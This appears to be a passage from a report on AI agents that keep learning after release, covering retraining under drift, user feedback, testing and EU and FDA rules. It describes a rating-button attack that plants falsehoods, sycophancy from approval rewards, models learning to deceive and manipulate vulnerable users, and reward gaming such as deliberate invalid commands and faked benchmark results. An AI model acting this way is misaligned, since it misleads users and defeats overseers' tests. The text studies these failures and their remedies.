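Retraining at an error threshold worked better when each new model took a long time to prepare, because no retrain could start while another was in progress, which left some retrains for after the drift. Its accuracy under abrupt drift rose from 49% to 72%, slightly above the calendar's. The calendar's lead therefore came partly from the limit on retrains and from where Dasari had set the threshold. When calendar retrains were scheduled every 500 cases but each new model took 520 cases to prepare, the system skipped every second retrain.

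Incremental updates didn't always help much. Without any retraining, they beat the model that was retrained on a schedule and frozen in between by nearly 12 percentage points on the artificial task and on network attacks, but by only about 1 point on loans. Dasari's model was also linear, meaning it only adds up weighted inputs. The results may not carry over to large neural networks, where many small updates can cause catastrophic forgetting.

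Every label in these runs was correct, free and available immediately. Sadeghian and colleagues delayed their labels by 800 cases. When they counted one retrain as equal to five or fewer wrong predictions, retraining at a fixed interval still had the best average rank of six policies, though its lead over an ADWIN trigger was not statistically significant. When they counted one retrain as equal to 200 wrong predictions, the fixed interval fell to fifth.

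For sales forecasts, scheduled retraining is enough because the shops record every sale anyway and demand changes slowly. It works less well for fraud, where criminals can change their methods while the company waits for labels. A schedule would not be enough by itself for the greeting robot, because getting labels takes up guests' attention. Dasari's incremental updates used a label for every case, which meant 10,000 labels in each run on the artificial task. To label every case, the robot would have to ask guests their names every time they crossed the lobby, even if it already knew them.

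## What goes wrong when people are the source of supervision?

The greeting robot cannot check the names that guests give it. If David says his name is Elvis, the robot will greet him as Elvis until somebody corrects it. The false name affects only David, but most AI products use one model for all their users, so a false answer from one person can change the model's output for everyone else. This can happen whether an agent learns on the job or engineers retrain it on what users have said.

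### Mistaken and hostile teachers

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and told people that it would get smarter the more they chatted with it. Some users set out to make it offensive. It posted racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Many of the worst posts came from a function that repeated whatever a user typed, which involves no learning. Microsoft never explained in detail how Tay learned, so the case is weaker evidence about the risks of learning from users than its fame suggests.

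Meta was more careful with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to the American public in August 2022. Users could rate its replies, but Meta saved the ratings for later training instead of using them to update the model while it was running. The chatbot still repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories within days, but it hadn't learned them from its users' ratings. In 2023, Meta's researchers trained a new version on the saved conversations, using methods meant to learn from helpful users and ignore those trying to trick the chatbot. The new version gave safer replies in difficult conversations, and people preferred it to the old one.

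A hostile user doesn't need special access to plant a falsehood in a model that learns from ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack that uses only prompts and the rating buttons. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the false one whenever it appears. If the developer later trains on the votes, the model becomes more likely to repeat the falsehood to other users.

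A small group can have a large influence because most people rate few messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's later chatbot, Meta AI, put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages. If 1 user in 10,000 were hostile and rated every message, while everyone else rated 1 message in 1,000, the hostile users would supply about 9% of all ratings.

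One remedy is to wait until several people agree. If each person independently gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, the majority of three people is wrong with a probability of

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

This cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8% but slows learning. If users type a new command once a week, a system like CML could learn it the first time someone types it, but waiting to hear from three people would take two more weeks. If the agent has to ask, and only a third of people reply, as with the Instagram agent, three answers take about nine questions.

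The calculation also fails when people coordinate, as Tay's attackers did, because their answers are not independent. Agreement doesn't help with personal facts, since only David can say what he likes to be called. A majority vote may also discard correct answers from people whose needs are unusual.

Another remedy is to filter out users who give bad feedback. Researchers at Meta found in 2022 that judging each user by all of their feedback works better than judging each piece separately, because hostile users tend to be hostile repeatedly. But the system then needs some history for each user. At one heart per 1,000 messages, an average user would have to receive 10,000 messages to build up a record of ten hearts.

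Han and colleagues noticed that users rarely put a heart on a chatbot's refusal, even when it was right to refuse. They tried to filter such cases out of the training data with a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. They then kept the data, including hostile examples, and relied on a separate safety score to counteract it.

### Approval in place of truth

Well-meaning users can also mislead a model by rewarding answers they like instead of correct ones. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update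 on 28 April.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals that score answers in different ways. This update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this addition, together with changes involving memory and more recent data, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI doesn't say how much each one contributed to the problem.

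A simple sum shows how an extra signal can have this effect:

$$R = R_{\text{main}} + w\,R_{\text{approval}}$$

Here $R$ is the total reward and $w$ is the weight engineers give to approval. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.8. With a weight of 0.1, the honest answer gets the higher total reward, 0.83 to 0.78. With a weight of 0.3, the flattering answer does, 0.94 to 0.89, even though it still scores lower on the main signal.

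OpenAI's checks before the release had the same weakness as the training. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release because of the positive trial.

Engineers planned and ran this update, so the fault lay in the ratings rather than in who started the learning. An agent that trained itself on the same ratings could go wrong in the same way. Because the engineers had kept the old version, they could restore it within about a day of deciding to.

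Han and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of approval better, because they changed only the weight given to approval in training. They trained a model to predict which messages would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness score came from an automatic judge they trained on experts' preferences. They tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts each.

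| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave hearts. But people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight on this reward said goodbye repeatedly.

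Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Some of these were only polite offers of more help, but training on approval can discourage useful questions too. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chatbots in commercial use, reports that users often don't give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and react only to the final answer. A model that predicts thumbs-ups therefore scores a long answer higher than a clarifying question. An agent trained this way could learn to stop asking for help, even when good answers had depended on its questions.

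*CharacterFlywheel* judged such signals unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning and now uses them only as additional scores when ranking candidate answers. Han and colleagues found that a lower weight avoided the repeated goodbyes, and they suggest counting hearts only for answers that already score well on helpfulness.

After withdrawing its update, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over bad behaviour even when users like the new version. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with answers that please at first and disappoint later, but it means waiting longer for each result. Han and colleagues also warn that long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a chatbot, can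 be much harder to predict from its replies.

### Steering the teacher

A model that gets its reward from users can also gain by influencing them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all of the test conversations. In each round of training, the model held 160 conversations per scenario, and another language model rated its replies as the user might. The researchers then trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs.

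They used four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations in all:

| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip or a table | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | Say the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | A choice that felt good at first | Leave out the dangers |
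| Politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. But every user in these runs rewarded it, which is unrealistic, especially in therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into a group that was easily influenced and rewarded harmful encouragement, and a group that preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

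A small calculation shows why training leads to this. Suppose that encouraging a harmful wish earns 1 point more than honest advice from the easily influenced users and 1 point less from everybody else. A model that encourages everyone gains

$$0.02 \times 1 - 0.98 \times 1 = -0.96$$

points per conversation compared with an honest one. A model that encourages only the 2% gains 0.02 points. The highest reward therefore goes to a model that can tell the two groups apart. In the experiment, the model saw a short profile of each user, including character traits. It still learned to target the right users when the profiles did not say that they were gullible.

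The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting it changed the form of the deception. The model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead cast doubt on whether the user should make the trip. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter identified most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce them from the borderline cases it let through.

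Standard tests also missed the problem. The model that targeted 2% of users scored the same on tests for sycophancy and toxic language as it had before the training. In the therapy setting, the examples of safe behaviour improved the test scores without reducing the harm, so they could make a dangerous model look safe.

A follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), found that the outcome depends on the setting as well as on the model. The researchers trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, in versions of three of the settings. Half of the simulated users were easily influenced, and for each model they measured how much more harmful its replies were to these users than to the others. This difference tended to shrink with model size in the therapy setting (rank correlation −0.84) but grow with it in the advice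 and politics settings (+0.81 and +0.72).

The therapy instructions gave the model the role of a therapist and described the user's weaknesses, and larger models seem to have responded more cautiously. In the other two settings, the model could detect the user's weakness only from their writing style, and larger models were better at detecting and exploiting it. When Eshuijs and colleagues added a therapist's role and explicit descriptions of the user's weaknesses to the advice setting, and removed the differences in style, the results were close to those for therapy.

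The protection in therapy came from safety training. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it behaved about as badly as the smallest models with it. Tests run beforehand would not have shown which models were at risk. Several Qwen models treated the two groups alike at first and differed widely by the end, and most of the seven safety benchmarks checked did not predict the outcome. A good result at release is therefore weak evidence of how an agent that keeps learning from its users will behave later.

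Both studies used simulated users and fairly small models, so they show that this kind of targeting can happen but not how common it is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites some related evidence from real conversations, in work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues on people's use of Claude. In some conversations, users' beliefs, values or actions drifted further from reality, and the users rated these conversations favourably. People can therefore approve of conversations that harm them, but this doesn't show that training on approval caused the harm.

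Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to target, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on most people. When a computer can check a task's result, the safest remedy is to rely on that check instead of the user's impression. For example, checking the booking system's records would have exposed the lie about the reservation.

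### Tired and absent teachers

A person who answers too many requests stops reading them. Mitchell and colleagues describe this "approval fatigue" among people who must repeatedly approve an agent's next step. If nearly every request is harmless, approving without reading is almost always the right answer, so people learn to do it.

Careless approvals are also poor training data. Suppose 5% of an agent's proposed actions are bad. An alert person rejects 90% of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones, so only about 0.5% of the approved actions are bad. A tired person rejects 10% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones, so about 4.6% of the approved actions are bad, hardly better than the 5% with no review. If the developer treats both people's approvals as proof of success, the agent learns to repeat many of its mistakes.

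Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers' fatigue can create a cycle. Tired reviewers approve plans that are confident, smooth and easy to skim, so training on their approvals produces more such plans, which are even harder to review properly. They present this as a risk, not a measured effect.

Careless approval also removes an agent's reason to ask. If the owner of the letters says yes to everything, the robot expects 7 points whether it waits for approval or acts at once, so waiting is worse if asking loses it any points.

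Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 developers how they supervise programming agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put more effort into the stages before and after, by writing instructions, agreeing on a plan and reviewing the finished code. To save time in the review, many relied on shortcuts:

- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the code.
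- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's summaries and changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Each shortcut can fail. An agent may depart from its plan, and the tests may miss the error, particularly if the agent wrote them. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing lines that "looked legit". Another still read and approved every line of serious work. Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks, which are less risky to leave unwatched. The interviews covered developers' practices and did not measure how many errors they miss.

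People who approve fewer of an agent's steps may be paying just as much attention. Experienced users of Claude Code approve each step less often but interrupt more often, perhaps because they save their attention for the moments that need it.

If an agent asks for help very rarely, though, people get out of practice. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a version of this problem an irony of automation. A machine takes over the routine work and leaves the operator with the rare, difficult cases, which require the skills that the routine work used to maintain. An agent that learns well on the job will make this worse, since its requests become rarer and harder. The operator also has to work out what has been happening before they can help.

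In a small example of this from Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, one developer wanted to change something as minor as a font size in agent-written code and spent a long time working out how the code worked. That shows a loss of familiarity with the code more than a loss of skill. For evidence of lasting damage to skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely on other people's studies of automation and AI use, and they describe some of these as initial.

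They suggest reducing fatigue by letting the agent act freely within set limits, having software check whatever needs no judgment, and grouping related actions into one review. To keep people alert, an organisation can rotate them between tasks or plant known errors in the agent's work to see whether they notice. To preserve their skills, it can have them regularly do the work without AI. But tracking how carefully people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and people may dislike systems that make them think harder before approving.

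Most users of consumer products have no duty to supervise, and they give little feedback. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contained any feedback. Much of that feedback was too vague to learn from, such as the single word "wrong". They also interviewed 16 regular users and identified four barriers to useful feedback. Users and the chatbot may lack a shared understanding of the task, and users may be unable to check the answer, put the problem into words or give enough detail.

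They then built an interface with six aids aimed at these barriers and compared it with ordinary ChatGPT. The 20 people who tried both gave more and better feedback with the aids. So some of the shortage comes from the product's design, not from people's unwillingness to help.

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examines feedback tools in a project with the online marketplace eBay. Of 40 popular products and features, 8 had no way to give feedback on the AI. The others often hid the feedback option in a menu or didn't explain what the feedback was about. In the project, 24 eBay staff evaluated some of these tools and 13 eBay users tried a new design. Within each group, people disagreed about whether a thumbs-down under an answer applied to part of the answer, the whole answer or the whole feature. A developer who trains on such ratings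 can't tell which one the user meant.

Most of the 13 users liked a short list of common problems to choose from, with a box for details. Frik and colleagues recommend that such lists include bias, offensive content and harm, which many products leave out. They tested their design as a mock-up with imagined problems, so they could not measure how much more feedback it would collect in real use.

In the tests, users with a scenario about an unhelpful answer went straight to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some of those with a more serious scenario, such as a potentially harmful answer, skipped the buttons and looked for a way to report the answer or contact customer support. A model that learns only from thumbs ratings may therefore get the least feedback on its most harmful answers.

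## How do the two ways of updating an agent differ in practice?

Learning during deployment and scheduled retraining differ in how soon a lesson takes effect, how many people it reaches and how easily someone can undo it. They differ less in their vulnerability to misleading feedback, which can harm both.

### A new date format

Suppose a software company with 50 developers has always put the month first in its dates. It opens an office in Madrid and decides to put the day first on invoices, so 25 November 2026 is now written 25/11/2026 instead of 11/25/2026. Nobody tells the developers' coding agent about the change.

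The agent can detect the change only from dates with a day number above 12. For example, 25/11/2026 must put the day first because there is no 25th month, but 03/04/2026 is valid in both formats. Of the 365 dates in a year, 221 have a day number above 12 and the other 144 are valid in both formats.

An agent that learns on the job asks the developer when it sees a date that doesn't fit, and stores the answer as a rule. Suppose that in each task it sees one existing invoice date, picked at random from the year, and has to write a new one. On average, it gets about 0.65 (144/221) tasks wrong before it sees such a date. If it only saw dates from the first twelve days of a month, it would never ask.

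An agent that doesn't learn may keep to the old format until engineers retrain it. If they retrain every $T$ days, and training and testing take $L$ days, a change at a random moment causes errors for $T/2 + L$ days on average. With $r$ affected tasks a day, the number of bad tasks is

$$r\left(\frac{T}{2} + L\right)$$

With 20 tasks a day, a retrain every 28 days and 5 days of work, the formula gives 380 bad tasks. It assumes that the engineers hear about the problem in time for the next retrain. If they don't, the errors continue for another 28 days, which adds 560 bad tasks.

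In practice, somebody would probably add a sentence to the agent's standing instructions, which takes minutes. For a rule this simple, the learning agent's main advantage is that it may notice the change before a customer complains. The delay matters more for lessons that are hard to put into words, such as what makes a piece of code easy to read.

The number of errors also depends on whether the developers' agents share a memory. If each agent has its own, the agents get about 33 tasks wrong in total and ask 50 questions, whereas agents that all share one memory need to ask only one question.

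But a shared memory also spreads wrong answers. Suppose developers answer wrongly 5% of the time and nobody notices for ten days. With a shared memory, there is a 5% chance of 200 bad tasks. With separate memories, two or three developers will probably end up with a bad rule and about four bad tasks each. The average is 10 bad tasks either way, but separate memories make a large failure much less likely.

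An agent can turn a correct answer into a rule that is too broad. For example, an agent that stores "put the day first" without limiting the rule to invoices will get the dates wrong in reports for American customers if those reports keep the old format. Engineers can make the same mistake when they retrain the agent, but they can look at examples from the whole company first.

A person can remove a wrong rule from an agent in seconds, as long as they delete it from the agent's stored memory. Smith (2026), in *Interview with Minji Park*, describes how Park and two colleagues tested this on 44 cases in which a user gave an AI model a piece of information and later replaced it. At first, leaving the old information out of the model's prompt worked as well as retracting it in the stored memory. But on the next turn, the old information came back in 31 of the 44 cases when the researchers had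 only left it out, and in none when they had retracted it. They have not yet tried the system with live users.

To undo a retrain, engineers restore the previous version, which also removes every other improvement in the new one. Undoing an update of either kind does not correct invoices that customers have already received.

| | The agent asks and stores a rule | Engineers retrain the model |
|---|---|---|
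| Who notices the change | The agent, if a date reveals it | Developers, customers or monitoring staff |
| Who decides what it learns | The developer who answers, often alone | Engineers, who can compare many examples |
| How long errors continue | Until the agent meets a revealing date and gets an answer | 19 days on average in this example |
| Whom the change reaches | One developer, or everyone who shares the memory | Everyone, often after a trial with a small group |
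| Who pays | Developers, through interruptions | The company, through engineers' time and computing |
| What somebody tests first | Often nothing, or only the new rule | The whole model, against the old version |
| How to undo it | Delete the rule from the memory | Restore the old version and lose its other improvements |

The effort needed to retrain an agent depends only partly on how many lessons it has to learn, whereas every question the agent asks takes somebody's time. So if hundreds of lessons have built up, retraining may take less effort than asking.

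### What engineers still decide

As with the greeting robot, no engineer takes part in the update, but engineers made most of the important decisions beforehand. They chose when the agent should ask and whether it stops work while it waits, and they decided to store the answer as text instead of changing the weights.

Engineers also set the limits on what an agent can learn from people during deployment. They have to decide whose answers count, how widely a rule based on those answers applies, and when it expires. They should probably also prevent any answer from changing some things, such as the agent's permission to send invoices.

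A rule for when an agent should ask for help needs to be maintained, even if it works at first. It can stop working when the agent's training rewards the wrong thing, as the makers of the programming tool Cursor discovered.

### Cursor's updates from user reactions

Some systems combine the two routes. The robots in Sirius learned from people's takeovers, but in rounds of retraining. Cursor has done something similar several times a day, with a very large number of users. It published its accounts of this training before SpaceX bought the company, so the practice may have changed since. The purchase was completed in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, and the tool became Grok Build in November, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

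The company first used the method on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how Tab learns from the suggestions that people accept or reject. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

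$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Training therefore teaches the model to make only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of being useful. The engineers choose that threshold when they set the points. Their actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

This kind of training works best on reactions to the current version, because an older version would have made different suggestions. Cursor therefore had to release new versions often. Releasing one and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but had fewer bad ones to ignore.

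*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, its software collected billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, turned their reactions into rewards and adjusted all the weights. Cursor released the new version only if it didn't do significantly worse on a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench. The post about Tab describes no such tests.

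The gains were modest in a comparison with real users. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster.

Training on live reactions also taught Composer to avoid bad scores without doing better work. At first, Cursor discarded any example that contained an invalid tool command, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make these errors deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't lower its score. The engineers fixed this by counting the invalid commands as failures.

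In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor wanted the model to ask when a request was ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward kept the incentive to ask from ever reversing. Without a correction, the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply. In terms of the formula for the value of asking, the reward gave too little weight to the cost of a question. Engineers noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

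Approval ratings can instead discourage useful questions, as the chatbots in *CharacterFlywheel* showed. A high number of questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent recognises its own ignorance, because it can also result from how engineers wrote the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will object. That is plausible for mistakes that programmers notice, but users are less likely to object to mistakes that please them, as the GPT-4o update did.

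Composer's training would probably not have taught it the invoice rule, because all users shared the same model and the reactions of 50 developers would have made up a tiny part of the data. If the model had learned the rule, it might have applied it to other companies where it was wrong. Jackson and colleagues were exploring versions of the model for particular organisations. They also expected feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents took on longer tasks.

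Another Cursor product, Bugbot, is closer to learning on the job. It reviews proposed changes to a program and points out possible bugs. Zhao writes in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that it learns from downvotes, developers' replies to its comments, and problems that human reviewers found but it missed. It turns these into candidate rules and checks them against new changes to the program. Rules that gather enough support start to influence reviews, and stop if they later get consistently bad reactions. Users can also edit or delete the rules.

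Bugbot could learn the invoice rule this way if a developer explained it in a reply, though it doesn't ask for the explanation. By the time of Zhao's post, developers had turned the feature on in more than 110,000 code repositories, and it had produced over 44,000 rules, fewer than one for every two repositories. The share of reported bugs that developers fixed rose from 52% at Bugbot's launch to about 78%, but that improvement came from engineers' offline experiments, so it isn't evidence that the learned rules work.

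### Testing an agent that keeps changing

A safety test covers the version of the agent that the testers examined. If the agent learns something the next day, the result may no longer hold.

A test result can also go out of date when the agent stays the same. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that a test measures software against written requirements, which may leave out something people want, and under assumptions about the conditions it will meet, which may be incomplete. In one of their examples, an agent that had to speed up a data storage program produced a version that was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but didn't store the data. Instead, it regenerated the test's predictable values whenever the test tried to read them.

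Either gap can open after release. The agent's old invoice dates were correct until the company changed the format, so no test at release could have caught the problem. Learning can close a gap like this, but nobody has tested the agent that results. Krentsel and colleagues recommend using evidence from deployment to revise the requirements and the tests, with people making the high-stakes judgments. They expect human judgment to become one of the main bottlenecks.

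The most direct remedy is to test every update, but this takes many trials when the failures that matter are rare. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, because $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. With a new version every five hours, they would need more than 14,000 trials a day. If they delay each update until testing is finished, the agent keeps making its old mistakes for longer. Dasari's simulations showed how much accuracy a frozen model can lose under drift.

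More updates also mean more chances for tests to miss a harmful one. Suppose 1% of updates would do serious harm and tests catch 90% of them. Each release then has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. With 12 releases a year, the chance of at least one harmful release is about 1%. With a release every five hours, or about 1,750 a year, it is 83%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to frequent updates, because a month's worth of changes is more likely to contain a harmful one than five hours' worth. Frequent releases also let engineers replace a bad version sooner if they notice the harm.

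Tests that compare each version only with the one before it can miss a series of small losses. If a test can't distinguish a drop of 0.2 points from chance, 50 updates could lower the score by 10 points without any update failing the test. Engineers can guard against this by also comparing each version with a fixed reference version.

If an agent stores rules, each customer may have a different version of it. A developer normally tests the agent with an empty memory, but a customer may use it with 20 rules. If each rule can be on or off, there are about a million combinations, which is too many to test.

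Engineers can make testing easier by limiting what the agent may change. They might let the coding agent store rules about formats and names, but not about passwords, permissions or when to ask for help. They can then test those limits once instead of testing every rule. However, the agent can't learn anything outside the limits, even things its engineers would want it to learn. A permitted rule can also do damage. For example, a new date format may break another program that sorts invoices by date.

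Readable memory lets people inspect each lesson before or after it takes effect, but this takes reviewers' time, and they get tired. A rule that looks sensible by itself may conflict with another. The agent may also fail to follow a rule, as Zhou and colleagues found when agents received rules as plain text.

Being able to restore an earlier version of the agent is useful whatever caused a failure. But someone has to notice the failure first, and by then the agent may have learned many other things. If engineers discover after a week that one of the updates made every five hours was bad, restoring the version before it also removes more than 30 later updates. Deleting one stored rule leaves the rest of what the agent has learned in place.

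In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) combine several of these remedies. In their design, a correction first goes into a memory, where people can undo it, and influences the agent within hours. Once enough corrections accumulate, the system can use them to train the weights, and it rejects the new version if quality scores fall.

The same design controls how much the agent may do without approval for each skill. The system tracks the share of the agent's outputs that needed correction. For example, if the limit is 5% and that share falls from 12% to 4% over three groups of tasks, the agent qualifies for more freedom, but a person must approve the change. If quality falls, the system withdraws the freedom automatically. Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate may just mean the reviewer has stopped paying attention, so they recommend planting occasional errors as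 a check.

There is little evidence so far that the whole arrangement works. Weber and Taneja, who work for a company called Pheo, ran a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per test and a language model as the judge. The pilot showed that changing how the system produced its answers could restore their quality after the topics shifted. It did not test whether corrections in memory later made good training data, and the threshold for moving them from memory to weights is still undecided.

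### Rules for systems that learn after approval

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates learning after release mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. These rules would not normally cover a coding agent that writes invoice dates, and the Act excludes fraud detection from its high-risk credit category.

Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it later learns from. Developers must eliminate or reduce the risk of such loops as far as possible and take suitable measures against any that remain. For example, a program that ranks job applicants might learn from how well the people it recommends do at work. If it wrongly gives graduates of some college low scores, the company won't hire them, and the program never gets evidence of its mistake. The coding agent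 could have a similar problem if it treated its own old invoices as proof of the company's format.

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. For many uses, including hiring, the provider can carry out this assessment itself. Article 43(4), which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the first assessment must have covered the change.

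The provider of the hiring program could therefore state in advance that the program will adjust how much weight it gives to work experience, within fixed limits and with a test after each adjustment. Those updates would not require a new assessment. If the program started judging applicants' faces in video interviews, the plan would not cover that change.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

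Articles 15 and 43 formally apply from different dates. The amended *Article 113* postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 15 is in Section 2. Article 43 is in Section 5, so it appears to have applied since the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. In practice, Article 43 has little effect until the postponed sections apply, because they define which systems are high-risk and what an assessment must check.

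The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again each time. The agency's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned changes, including whether they happen automatically and whether they differ between hospitals
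- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks

A company that makes a program for reading X-rays could plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner and release the new version only if it missed no more cancers than the old one. Using the program to diagnose a different disease would normally require a new application to the regulator.

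Both sets of rules suit changes that a developer can describe in advance, but an agent that asks for help is most useful when it meets something nobody foresaw. A developer might address this by describing the kinds of lesson the agent may learn, their limits and the tests they must pass, rather than each lesson. It is unclear how general such a description can be under European law. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE. The FDA's guidance recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, so a plan to let a device learn whatever doctors teach it would be unlikely to qualify.
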